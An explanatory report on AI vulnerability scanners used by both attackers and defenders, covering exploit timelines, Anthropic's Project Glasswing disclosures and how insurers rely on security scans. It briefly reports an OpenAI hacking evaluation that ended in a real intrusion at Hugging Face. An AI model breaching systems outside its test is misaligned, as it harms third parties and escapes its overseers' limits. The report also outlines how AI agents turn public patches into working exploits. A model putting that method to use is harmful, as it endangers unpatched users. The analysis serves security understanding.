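# The risks of using the same AI tools to attack computer systems and to assess their defences

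## Tools that serve both attackers and assessors

An AI scanner is a language model with tools that searches program code or live computer systems for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's orders or take over the machine that holds them. Criminals and state hackers use AI scanners to find ways to break into systems. Software makers and the organisations that run their software use them to find and repair the same mistakes. Assessors, meaning anyone who judges a system's defences, also use them. An assessor may be a tester whom a company pays to attack its system, a firm that sells security ratings, or an insurer deciding whether to cover a company against break-ins.

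Using the same AI tools for attack and assessment creates two risks. When one side finds a flaw, the other can learn of it before anyone has repaired it. And if the defender's and assessor's scanners are similar, both may miss the same flaw, so the second check adds little.

### One flaw in a web shop

WooCommerce is software that turns a website into a shop. It runs on WordPress, a program for building websites, and shop owners add features to it with plugins from other companies. In 2026 one of those plugins, Wholesale Lead Capture, had a critical flaw. *PHP Webshell Campaign Targets WordPress Through WooCommerce Bug* (Mascellino, 2026) described attackers using the flaw to upload web shells. A web shell is a small program that sits on the server among the shop's own pages and carries out commands its owner sends over the web, so whoever plants one can copy customer records or lock the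 shop owner out. Code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability in this way is called an exploit.

The flaw was already publicly listed as CVE-2026-27540. A CVE identifies a disclosed vulnerability, so that the plugin's maker, the shop and the press can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Third-party WooCommerce plugin hits WordPress sites with PHP backdoor*, noted that a patch had come out shortly before, but shops that had not installed it remained vulnerable. Jungco (2026), in *WooCommerce Plugin Flaw Under Attack*, reported more than 100,000 attempts to exploit the flaw.

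The discovery of a software flaw usually stays out of public view. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) is a diary of one such discovery. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, set out to find a flaw with two free language models. One of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking at WordPress plugins, which account for over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities, and particularly at those that handle files. Otto chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor that runs on more than 40,000 sites, and followed the models' instructions through its code without knowing what most of the terms meant. Otto found a flaw that lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator never intended. Finding it, testing it and writing it up took six hours. An outside body confirmed the flaw within a day, and it received a CVE. A criminal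 could have followed the same steps, up to sending the report.

In September 2026 Sansec, a Dutch company that protects web shops, found attackers exploiting a flaw in two other shop systems, Magento and Adobe Commerce. Sansec's *StyleSmuggler* (2026) reports that the attackers could run their own programs on a shop's server without an account, and that no patch existed. A vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or uses it is called a zero-day.

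Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure or fix and its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an average of minus seven days from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. That average covers only flaws that were exploited, and most organisations run software with many flaws that nobody ever attacks.

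### The same tools in both hands since 1995

In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a program that probed the computers on a network for about a dozen known weaknesses. They described it in *What SATAN Is* (1995) as an aid to administrators that reported problems without exploiting them. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which issued public warnings about internet security, agreed about its purpose but expected others to use it to find victims, because it was free, easy to use and worked remotely.

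Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, put ready-made exploits into one free package for testing defences. In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for its traces in four years of records from honeypots, which are decoy computers that log attacks. They found that attackers tried new exploits within about a day of release and stopped using them a day or two later.

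Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that testers use to imitate an intruder inside a client's network. Britain's National Crime Agency said pirated copies had been criminals' "go-to" intrusion tool since the mid-2010s. In June 2024 it led an international operation that took down 593 of 690 internet addresses hosting them.

Sandle (2026), in *AI-powered hacking tools are becoming a new weapon for cybercriminals*, reports that criminals are increasingly adopting AI tools for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a client's own systems for pay. Dual use predates these AI tools, and the older cases suggest that useful testing tools are unlikely to stay with testers.

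But SATAN and AI scanners differ in what they contain. The CERT Coordination Center pointed out that the weaknesses SATAN looked for were already known. The danger came from putting existing knowledge into an easy-to-use program, and it fell on sites that had not yet acted on that knowledge. An administrator who worked through SATAN's list had closed every hole that it could show an attacker, at least until someone extended it. An AI scanner has no such list for an administrator to work through.

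### How an AI scanner works

Rule-based scanners compare their targets with descriptions that people wrote in advance. Some examine code without running it and flag, for instance, any place where text from a visitor goes straight into a database command. Others send prepared requests to a running site and check the responses. A scanner gives the same results every time it applies the same rules to the same target. It can raise false alarms, and it misses any flaw its rules do not cover.

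An AI scanner consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. It works in a loop of four steps rather than from a fixed list.

1. Read. The model takes in source code, or the responses of a live site, and narrows the search to promising parts. In a web shop that might be the form through which trade customers send documents.
2. Guess. The model proposes a specific mistake, for example that the form checks a file's name but not its contents. Language models suit this step because most new flaws are variants of old ones, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues in an explainer on AI and software flaws, and the training data hold a great many old ones.
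3. Test. The harness tries the guess out, ideally on a copy of the system in isolation. The model may write the test itself, or it may drive older tools such as a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks. It then uses the result to refine the guess or drop it.
4. Report. The scanner describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and often proposes a patch. A person should then decide whether the finding is real.

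How well this works depends heavily on step three. Czarniak separates flaws by whether the scanner gets an unmistakable signal when an attempt succeeds. Mistakes in how a program handles memory give such a signal because the program crashes. This is why AI scanners have found so many flaws in browsers and operating systems, which are written largely in languages prone to these mistakes.

A business-logic flaw, where behaviour is technically valid but breaks the rules the application was meant to enforce, gives no such signal. An online shop that accepts the same discount code ten times in one order is running as programmed. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the owner intended, which may not appear anywhere in the program. When a test for this kind of flaw has no clear outcome, the scanner cannot reliably tell whether the flaw is absent or it built the test badly. It can also make the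 opposite error, as in Czarniak's example of a malformed test that crashes an unrelated process, which the model then takes for success.

A language model can report flaws that do not exist when it reads a long program. For example, a program might accept dangerous input on line 10 and clean it on line 500. A rule-based scanner that traces the data step by step can follow it all the way, but a language model weighs all the text at once and may miss the later line. Its output also involves chance, so two complete runs over the same target can give different findings.

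Neither kind of scanner can certify that software is safe. CSET traces this to mathematical results, including Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every possible program. An empty report means only that one tool found nothing on one pass.

### What the scanners could do by the end of 2026

AI scanners can now find critical flaws in software that much of the web depends on, and attackers have used AI to help write exploits for real break-ins. Both happened in one case from October 2026.

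Researchers using AI found two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language in which WordPress and many other web programs are written. According to OpenAI, they found the flaws before any attacker did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). They kept the matter secret so that the PHP project could prepare a fix, but on October 20 somebody leaked the flaws' existence, though not how they worked. The project announced an emergency release for the next day, one day earlier than planned (The Hacker News, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

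By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, a group with suspected links to China used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government, according to *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026).

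Some of the exposure had little to do with AI. The PHP project repairs only its four most recent versions. Just before the fix, the security company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported an older version, 59% of those that reported any version. Nobody had yet confirmed that the older versions shared the flaws, but if they did, the machines' owners had no patch from the project to install.

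Defenders have results at a similar scale. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a programme that uses OpenAI's models to look for bugs in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs from the first week, with 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. Maintainers must then separate real flaws from plausible false ones, which is slow. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them.

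Britain's AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models exceeded both trends. A newer version of one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, was the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

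### Who is involved, and what the balance measures

Only the software maker can properly fix a flaw, and the maker may be Adobe or one unpaid volunteer. The shop, hospital or ministry that runs the software has to install the fix, and may not know that it uses the software. Assessors such as insurers and rating firms often see even less, because they commonly rely on outside-in scans, which examine only an organisation's internet-facing systems. Among attackers, criminals mostly want money, while states want information and lasting access and are more patient.

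The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker gains from extra effort or better tools compared with a defender. It is distinct from the asymmetry, which existed long before AI, that an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender must protect everything. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies conclude that AI can more easily reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws and prepare attacks than to check alerts and install patches, because defensive work requires people to coordinate and avoid breaking things. They expect attackers to gain in the near term and think defenders may gain in the longer run, but they also say that there is no widely accepted way to measure these capabilities.

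Suppose a shop's software has 20 flaws and a scanner finds 15 of them. If the software's maker runs the scanner first and the shop installs every patch, a criminal with the same scanner finds nothing. If the shop installs the patches a week late, the criminal needs only one of the 15 flaws to break in. The scanner is the same in both cases, so who benefits depends on whether the shop patches before the criminal attacks. The other five flaws remain either way. An insurer that checks the patched software with the same scanner will see a clean result, but a more skilled attacker, or one with a different tool, may still find a flaw.

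Each part of the example raises a question that needs evidence to answer. What passes between attackers and defenders, and how quickly does a defender's discovery become an attacker's exploit? What do both sides' tools miss, and who bears the loss when an assessor's tool misses it too? Which side has gained more so far?

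## How a defender's finding becomes an attacker's exploit

A scanner can find a flaw in minutes, but the finding protects nobody until users install a fix. This usually takes six steps. A scan turns up a possible flaw. People triage it by checking that it is real and judging how serious it is. They report it privately to the maintainer, the person or team in charge of the software. The maintainer writes a fix, a public notice follows, usually with a CVE identifier, and users install the new version. With each step, more people know about the flaw, and an attacker who learns of it has less left to work out.

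### From the scan to the private report

A defender's scan gives an attacker nothing unless the results leak. But an attacker can scan the same program, and needs no one's permission if it is open source. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery of the same bugs is becoming more common, because if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives no figure for how often this happens.

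For a defender, triage mainly takes time. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, rate it, check that no fix exists already and write a report that a stranger can follow. An attacker can skip most of this, because a successful break-in proves that the flaw is real.

Hints about a flaw begin to leak when it is privately reported. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in OCaml, received a private report of a flaw that a model had found. According to KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, Madhavapeddy then pointed an AI agent at roughly the right part of the code as an experiment, with no line number or description of the flaw. The agent found several related problems and built a working exploit against a test server in under a minute.

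The security writer Schneier (2026) concluded in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an AI agent to find it. That undermines embargoes, in which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps quiet until the fix is ready. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes, thinks open-source projects will need new procedures. However, Madhavapeddy's hint was unusually good because it came from someone who had seen the report. Most rumours are vaguer, and some are wrong.

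The PHP2Shell leak of October 2026 revealed only that the flaws existed. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, cites Amazon's finding that exploit attempts reached its decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. The timing fits attackers working from the leak, but some of them may already have known about the flaws.

### From the fix to installation

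Open-source maintainers often write their fixes in public so that others can check them. Anyone could read Madhavapeddy's proposed fix for two weeks before the matter was closed. According to KIberblick, Madhavapeddy's web server logged probes for exactly this kind of flaw about ten minutes after the fix was posted. Bots constantly try common attacks on web servers, so the timing may be a coincidence.

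A fix is useful to an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. It may change only a few lines in a million-line program, and those lines often reveal the mistake. If the new version checks the length of a message, for example, the old one presumably didn't. An attacker who compares the two versions can start from the changed lines instead of searching the whole program as the defender did.

The comparison is harder when the maker ships only machine code, without the readable source. Even so, researchers showed in 2008 that it can lead an attacker to a working exploit. *CyberBinGym* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do this from machine code alone. An agent must run the program and learn from what happens, because reading the code alone suggests more possible behaviour than the program really has.

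Attackers have an easier task when software is open source, because a published fix shows them a flaw that the developers have already done the hard work of identifying. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its fixes in the source code before the update containing them reaches users, an interval known as the patch gap. The test used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without its developer's supervision. Working on its own, with about $1,000 of computing, the model turned published fixes into exploits for six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

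Attackers have automated the same work. Google's threat researchers found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*; Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). The program monitored popular web applications for security updates and compared the code before and after each one. It then identified what the update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without human involvement.

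The public notice of a flaw is sometimes all an attacker needs to start. Ezra and Zhang describe one operator who, on 31 August 2026, set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws that the maker of a print-management program had disclosed four days earlier. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and went from an empty workspace to their first real break-in in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

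The last step, installation, is the slowest. Even critical systems can stay unpatched for months or years after a fix is available, according to studies that *CyberBinGym* cites. People who report flaws try to give users time to install a patch by withholding technical details after its release. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets this wait at 30 days for reports from January 2027 onwards, down from 45. But if a model can reconstruct the details from the patch within hours, withholding them mostly delays attackers who don't have such a model.

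### Project Glasswing's findings and fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 companies and organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic separately ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and people often confuse the two efforts and their counts.

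Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Outsiders can't track what happened to these flaws because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly. Mozilla's experience suggests the process can go well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing the model. But each fix also gave anyone comparing that release with the previous one a clue to the flaw it corrected.

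*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes public figures showing that by May 22 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. Of these, 97 had patches. Only 467 had gone through triage, and Anthropic had sent the other 1,129 unchecked because the maintainers asked for them that way.

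Anthropic estimated that 530 of the 1,596 disclosed flaws were of high or critical severity. Maintainers had patched 97 flaws in total, including 75 of those 530.

Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allowed them before publication. Some were fixing flaws without announcing it, which made the fixes hard to count. The reports were also adding to the work of overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have now passed for the May reports. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed more patches but also a much longer queue.

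| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is only a possible flaw flagged by a model. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the November candidates, about 17%, and judged 6,009 of them real. Yet only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the remaining confirmed findings are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it has lacked the capacity to report. It calls human triage "the rate limiting step".

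In October Anthropic tried to hand the checking of findings over to software maintainers. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) announced OSS Scanner, which scans a project for free and sends the findings straight to its maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program built into many devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

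Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because so many reports were arriving from all sources. Attackers can now read these reports as soon as the maintainers can.

### What the critics dispute

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic had already explained in May that it was withholding details because publishing them before a patch is widely installed puts users at risk.

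Anthropic's public ledger partly meets the demand for evidence. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the finding wasn't invented or rewritten after the hash was published. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious.

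Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed the ledger closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of 37,966 findings were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and competes for attention in this market. KIberblick checked the figures and found them accurate but incomplete. The figure of 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied.

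The wider count also changes the trend. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, so about 208 more had gained patches by November, rather than 15. The models produced 11,813 new candidates over the same period. Even on the wider count, which favours Anthropic, that is more than 50 new candidates for every new patch.

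The 1,654 entries marked as duplicates mainly show how often Claude reported one bug twice, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also emphasised these entries, and Garrity's interpretation of them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first seems wrong. Removing such duplicates also explains why some of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November. Better evidence that others were finding flaws first is Garrity's earlier report, from September, that projects had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic told them.

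The criticism of the findings' quality holds up better. Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings were real covers only those that outside firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also overrated severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

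VulnCheck adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was oversold. The number could also be low because the fixes came in time, and the count is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment by November 11.

### Why a backlog is dangerous, and why disclosure continues

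*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidate vulnerabilities at the pace of the first two months. Garrity expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws in that time, and wondered how many of those flaws attackers would exploit first.

An unreported finding does not make software weaker, because the flaw was there before the scan. The danger depends on how many other people can find the flaw. If only Anthropic had a model that could find it, a flaw waiting in the queue to be reported would be hardly more dangerous than one nobody had found. Once others have similar models, the queue is a rough list of what they can find too. If 4,000 real flaws are waiting and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one in a given month, they would find about 40 a month.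 If better or cheaper models raised that chance to 3%, they would find about 120 a month, even if Anthropic changed nothing.

Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadlines for this reason. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, it will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and all others after 45. If a maintainer does not answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep their seven-day limit. The company makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose fix requires changing a shared internet standard.

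Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that maintainers now have two thirds less time to check, fix and release. Some have already missed a deadline three times as long, and Anthropic is giving them another 30 days. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to them. The gap is sizeable, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports counted in November went to maintainers without the outside firms' check.

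Publishing a flaw that has no fix reveals it to attackers who had missed it. The argument for publishing anyway is that it lets the people endangered by the flaw protect themselves. A hospital, for example, can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine while it waits for a patch. A publication deadline also gives a slow maker a reason to hurry, though it does little for a volunteer with 45 reports to read.

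Which argument is stronger depends mostly on the rate of rediscovery. A long private window is safer for everyone if a flaw would otherwise stay unknown for a year, but it mainly keeps users uninformed if attackers are likely to find the flaw within weeks. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but hasn't published the rate, so outsiders cannot judge whether the shorter, 30-day window is the right length.

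Similar reasoning applied to Glasswing's partners, who at first could not freely share what they had found. In May Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic changed the rules amid this pressure, Quartz (2026) reported. Critics had worried that the old rules would leave smaller organisations behind.

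### Reports and scanning tools as targets

Published findings can also reach attackers slowly, as training data. When a disclosure window closes, Anthropic's ledger can include the flaw's location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. Together with the public fix, these form an example of a mistake, its explanation and its repair. Since most new flaws are variants of old ones, a model trained on many such examples should get better at spotting new variants, for attackers and defenders alike. How much this adds is hard to say, because developers seldom disclose what they train on. An agent with web access can read the report the day it appears, without waiting for a new model to be trained on it.

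A security report is more useful to a thief before it is published. A penetration tester's report lists weaknesses the client has yet to repair, often with proof that they can be exploited, and the tester, the client and the client's insurer may each hold a copy. Anthropic's findings pass through six outside firms as well as the maintainers. Publishing only hashes keeps the details out of the public ledger, but each organisation still has to protect its copies.

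The tools that produce such reports can have flaws too. Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* describes one from May 2026 in the 0DIN AI Scanner, a program from Mozilla's AI security team that tests the safety of AI models and does not search code for vulnerabilities. Anyone with a login could run commands on the server that hosted the scanner and steal passwords and the keys to other services. On a shared installation, they might also have reached other organisations' data. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and attackers reportedly used it. Mozilla fixed it in version 1.4.1. It is unclear how many organisations ran the program, so the case is limited evidence of how often this happens.

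AI tools can cause harm directly while being tested. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking abilities ended in a real intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

Attackers can also tamper with a component that many tools share. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many language models, so it suits a harness well. In March 2026 attackers released a compromised version that was available for 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, installed it in that time and later reported a breach, according to Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*. Mercor's customers had not chosen LiteLLM and could not have found it by checking their own systems.

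## How insurers use scans, and what a shared error does to their losses

An insurer covering one of Mercor's customers would have been even further removed from the compromised LiteLLM package than the customer. But insurers have to judge the defences of thousands of companies, mostly from outside, and scans are one of the few ways to do it.

A cyber insurance policy covers the costs of a break-in, such as investigators, lawyers and lost business. The customer pays a premium and usually bears the first part of any loss, the deductible. The insurer pays the rest up to a limit. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to cover a customer, at what price and on what conditions.

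### From a scan to a price

Suppose the web shop with the faulty wholesale plugin applies for cover. It fills in a questionnaire about its defences, for example whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. The insurer then runs an outside-in scan, or buys a rating from a firm that runs them. One such firm, SecurityScorecard, describes its method in *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* (2023). It maps the internet addresses that belong to a company, records what it can observe there, such as software with a known CVE, and converts the observations into scores. An insurer may also require a penetration test, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, an organisation of insurance chief executives.

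An insurer first decides whether to cover a company. Allianz turned away one financial company because its computers and network were poorly protected. The rating firm Black Kite told Hinton that some insurers use a score threshold to make this decision. If the insurer offers cover, the underwriter sets the premium, limit and deductible, and may require the customer to fix certain problems first. Some insurers lower the deductible for customers who use the security services they recommend.

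Insurers can keep scanning customers' systems after a policy starts and send them alerts about the results. On July 17, 2026, the cyber insurance company Coalition warned affected customers about two flaws in WordPress that together let an attacker take over a site without logging in (Coalition, *WP2Shell Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). An alert helps only customers who notice it and can act on it. In one survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk-management services in their policy.

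Scans may have little effect on the price of insurance. Pain and Romanosky's report includes an analysis by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who studied American contracts that a large insurance broker sold between 2019 and 2022. Companies with more past incidents or worse outside ratings were more likely to have insurance. This could mean that riskier companies sought cover or that insurers chose them, so Ning used the broker's surveys from 2021 and 2022 to separate companies that intended to apply from those that got a policy. The questionnaire score predicted which companies got a policy, but the outside rating did not, and it did not meaningfully change the premium either. Insurers mostly limited their risk by capping how much they would pay.

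Ning suggests caution about the result because usually only large insurers have access to the ratings, and learning how reliable they are takes time. Rating firms also adjust some scores after an incident, which makes past ratings look more predictive than the scores underwriters saw at the time.

Even if premiums closely followed security ratings, they might do little to improve companies' security. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security.

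### Where insurers use AI

Ning's data end in 2022, and some insurers now describe a much larger role for scans. Coalition gives the most detailed account. Its April 2026 article *After Mythos* describes continuous scanning of every customer's internet-facing systems, with AI agents reassessing each customer in near real time. Its product page *AI ADVANTAGE* adds that AI analyses data from internet-wide scans and honeypots and ranks the resulting alerts for each customer.

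Chubb's services include contacting customers with vulnerable systems and sending alerts within hours of a new flaw's discovery, neither of which necessarily requires AI. Snape's *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* reports that some insurers, which it does not name, use AI-powered scanning tools to avoid lengthy questionnaires.

The AI that Coalition describes mostly sorts scan results. In April it presented tools that search for unlisted flaws, like AI scanners, as something it could adopt for all its customers, not something it already ran on their systems. The difference matters for shared error because an AI that only ranks known flaws can misjudge them but adds no new way to find unknown ones.

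Coalition argues that insurers who check their customers' security once a year will lose out to those who check continuously. The better-informed insurers will pick the safer customers and leave the riskier ones to their competitors, who won't notice until the claims come in. This is plausible, but the argument also helps Coalition sell its product.

### Do ratings predict claims?

Two studies have tested this, and Marsh McLennan, a professional services firm that owns a large insurance broker, ran or helped to run both. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) covered 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through the firm. It compared each organisation's Bitsight rating at the start of a year with whether the organisation reported a malicious attack to its insurer during that year. The incident rate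 was 2.35% across almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021.

Organisations with ratings between 300 and 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those with 750 or more. Those rated between 650 and 700 were 1.5 times as likely. Differences of this size help insurers sort a large group of customers by risk, but they are a poor guide to which customers will have an incident. If a top-rated company had a 2% chance of an incident in a year, a company in the lowest band would have a chance of about 9.6%, so about nine in ten companies in that band would have no incident that year.

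Bitsight's overall rating ranked fifth among the measures that Marsh McLennan tested. Patching cadence, which reflects how many important flaws a company has and how quickly it patches them, ranked first. Bitsight had given more weight to other factors, and planned to use the study to revise the rating. Any test of the revised rating would need fresh claims data, because a formula will fit the data used to shape it.

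SecurityScorecard's paper, written with Marsh McLennan, covers about 12,000 organisations and incidents from 2019 to 2021. It reports an incident rate of 3.1%, although its breakdown by company size implies a rate closer to 3.9%. Seven of its factors had predictive power, and the strongest was the security of individual computers, followed by patching.

Company size complicates both results. In SecurityScorecard's data, the incident rate was 1.6% for companies with revenue under $100 million and 9.9% for those above $1 billion. A big company has more machines for a scan to find faults in and for an attacker to try, so a rating could seem to predict attacks when it is partly measuring size. SecurityScorecard partly addressed this by testing each size band separately. It found a predictive factor in three of the four bands, but only statistical noise among companies with revenue between $500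 million and $1 billion.

Neither paper states who paid for the work. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard supplied the ratings and published the results, and a poor result would have hurt their sales. Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data, which kept either firm from tuning its ratings to fit but also stops outsiders from checking the analysis. The two studies also draw on the same company's clients in nearly the same years, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

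Taken with Ning's analysis, they suggest that ratings contain real information that insurers made little use of up to 2022, but they can't show whether a modern AI scanner's findings would predict claims any better, because the ratings came from older kinds of scan.

### How a scan misleads an insurer

The best-documented error is the false alarm. In November 2026 Black Kite reported on a scan of 18,160 companies that supply AI products or services. According to Hinton, the scan flagged at least one critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200 companies. Each flag meant that a system's software version matched one with a known flaw. But a maker can repair an old version without changing its number, and an outside scan cannot detect the repair. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, therefore calls a flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

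Black Kite checked one flag more closely, for a flaw called Rapid Reset. An attacker can use it to knock a web service offline, but only if the service has a feature called HTTP/2 switched on. Version numbers suggested that 2,902 companies were exposed. When Black Kite tested for HTTP/2 directly, it confirmed that 963 were exposed and found the feature off on every system it checked at 1,059. The other 880 were behind delivery networks that blocked the test. An insurer that relied on version numbers alone would have marked down more than a thousand companies for a flaw that attackers could not use against them.

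Black Kite counted only the 963. Dikbiyik did not describe a similar test for the other findings, so it is unclear how many of the 6,200 companies would still be found to have a critical flaw if those findings were tested too.

A scan can also become outdated soon after it is done. A shop that passes in January may install a vulnerable plugin in March, and an insurer that scans once a year will still be charging a premium based on the January result. The number of claims this causes has to be inferred. The Marsh McLennan study suggests that older scans are still useful, since ratings from the start of the year predicted incidents over the following months.

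It is also a prediction, though a reasonable one, that companies will game their security scores. Schneier, in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, quotes a paper that warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people start aiming at it. A company can raise its score by repairing a weakness or by hiding it from outside view, and hiding it may be cheaper. The paper adds that scores may drift towards whatever is easy to measure, especially when private firms with their own incentives design them. SecurityScorecard encourages companies to aim at its score by telling them that work on its seven factors may lower their insurance quote. If Ning is right that ratings barely affected premiums up to 2022, companies had little reason to game them in the years that the studies cover. They will have more reason as insurers rely on scores more, and the old evidence will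 then overstate how well the scores work.

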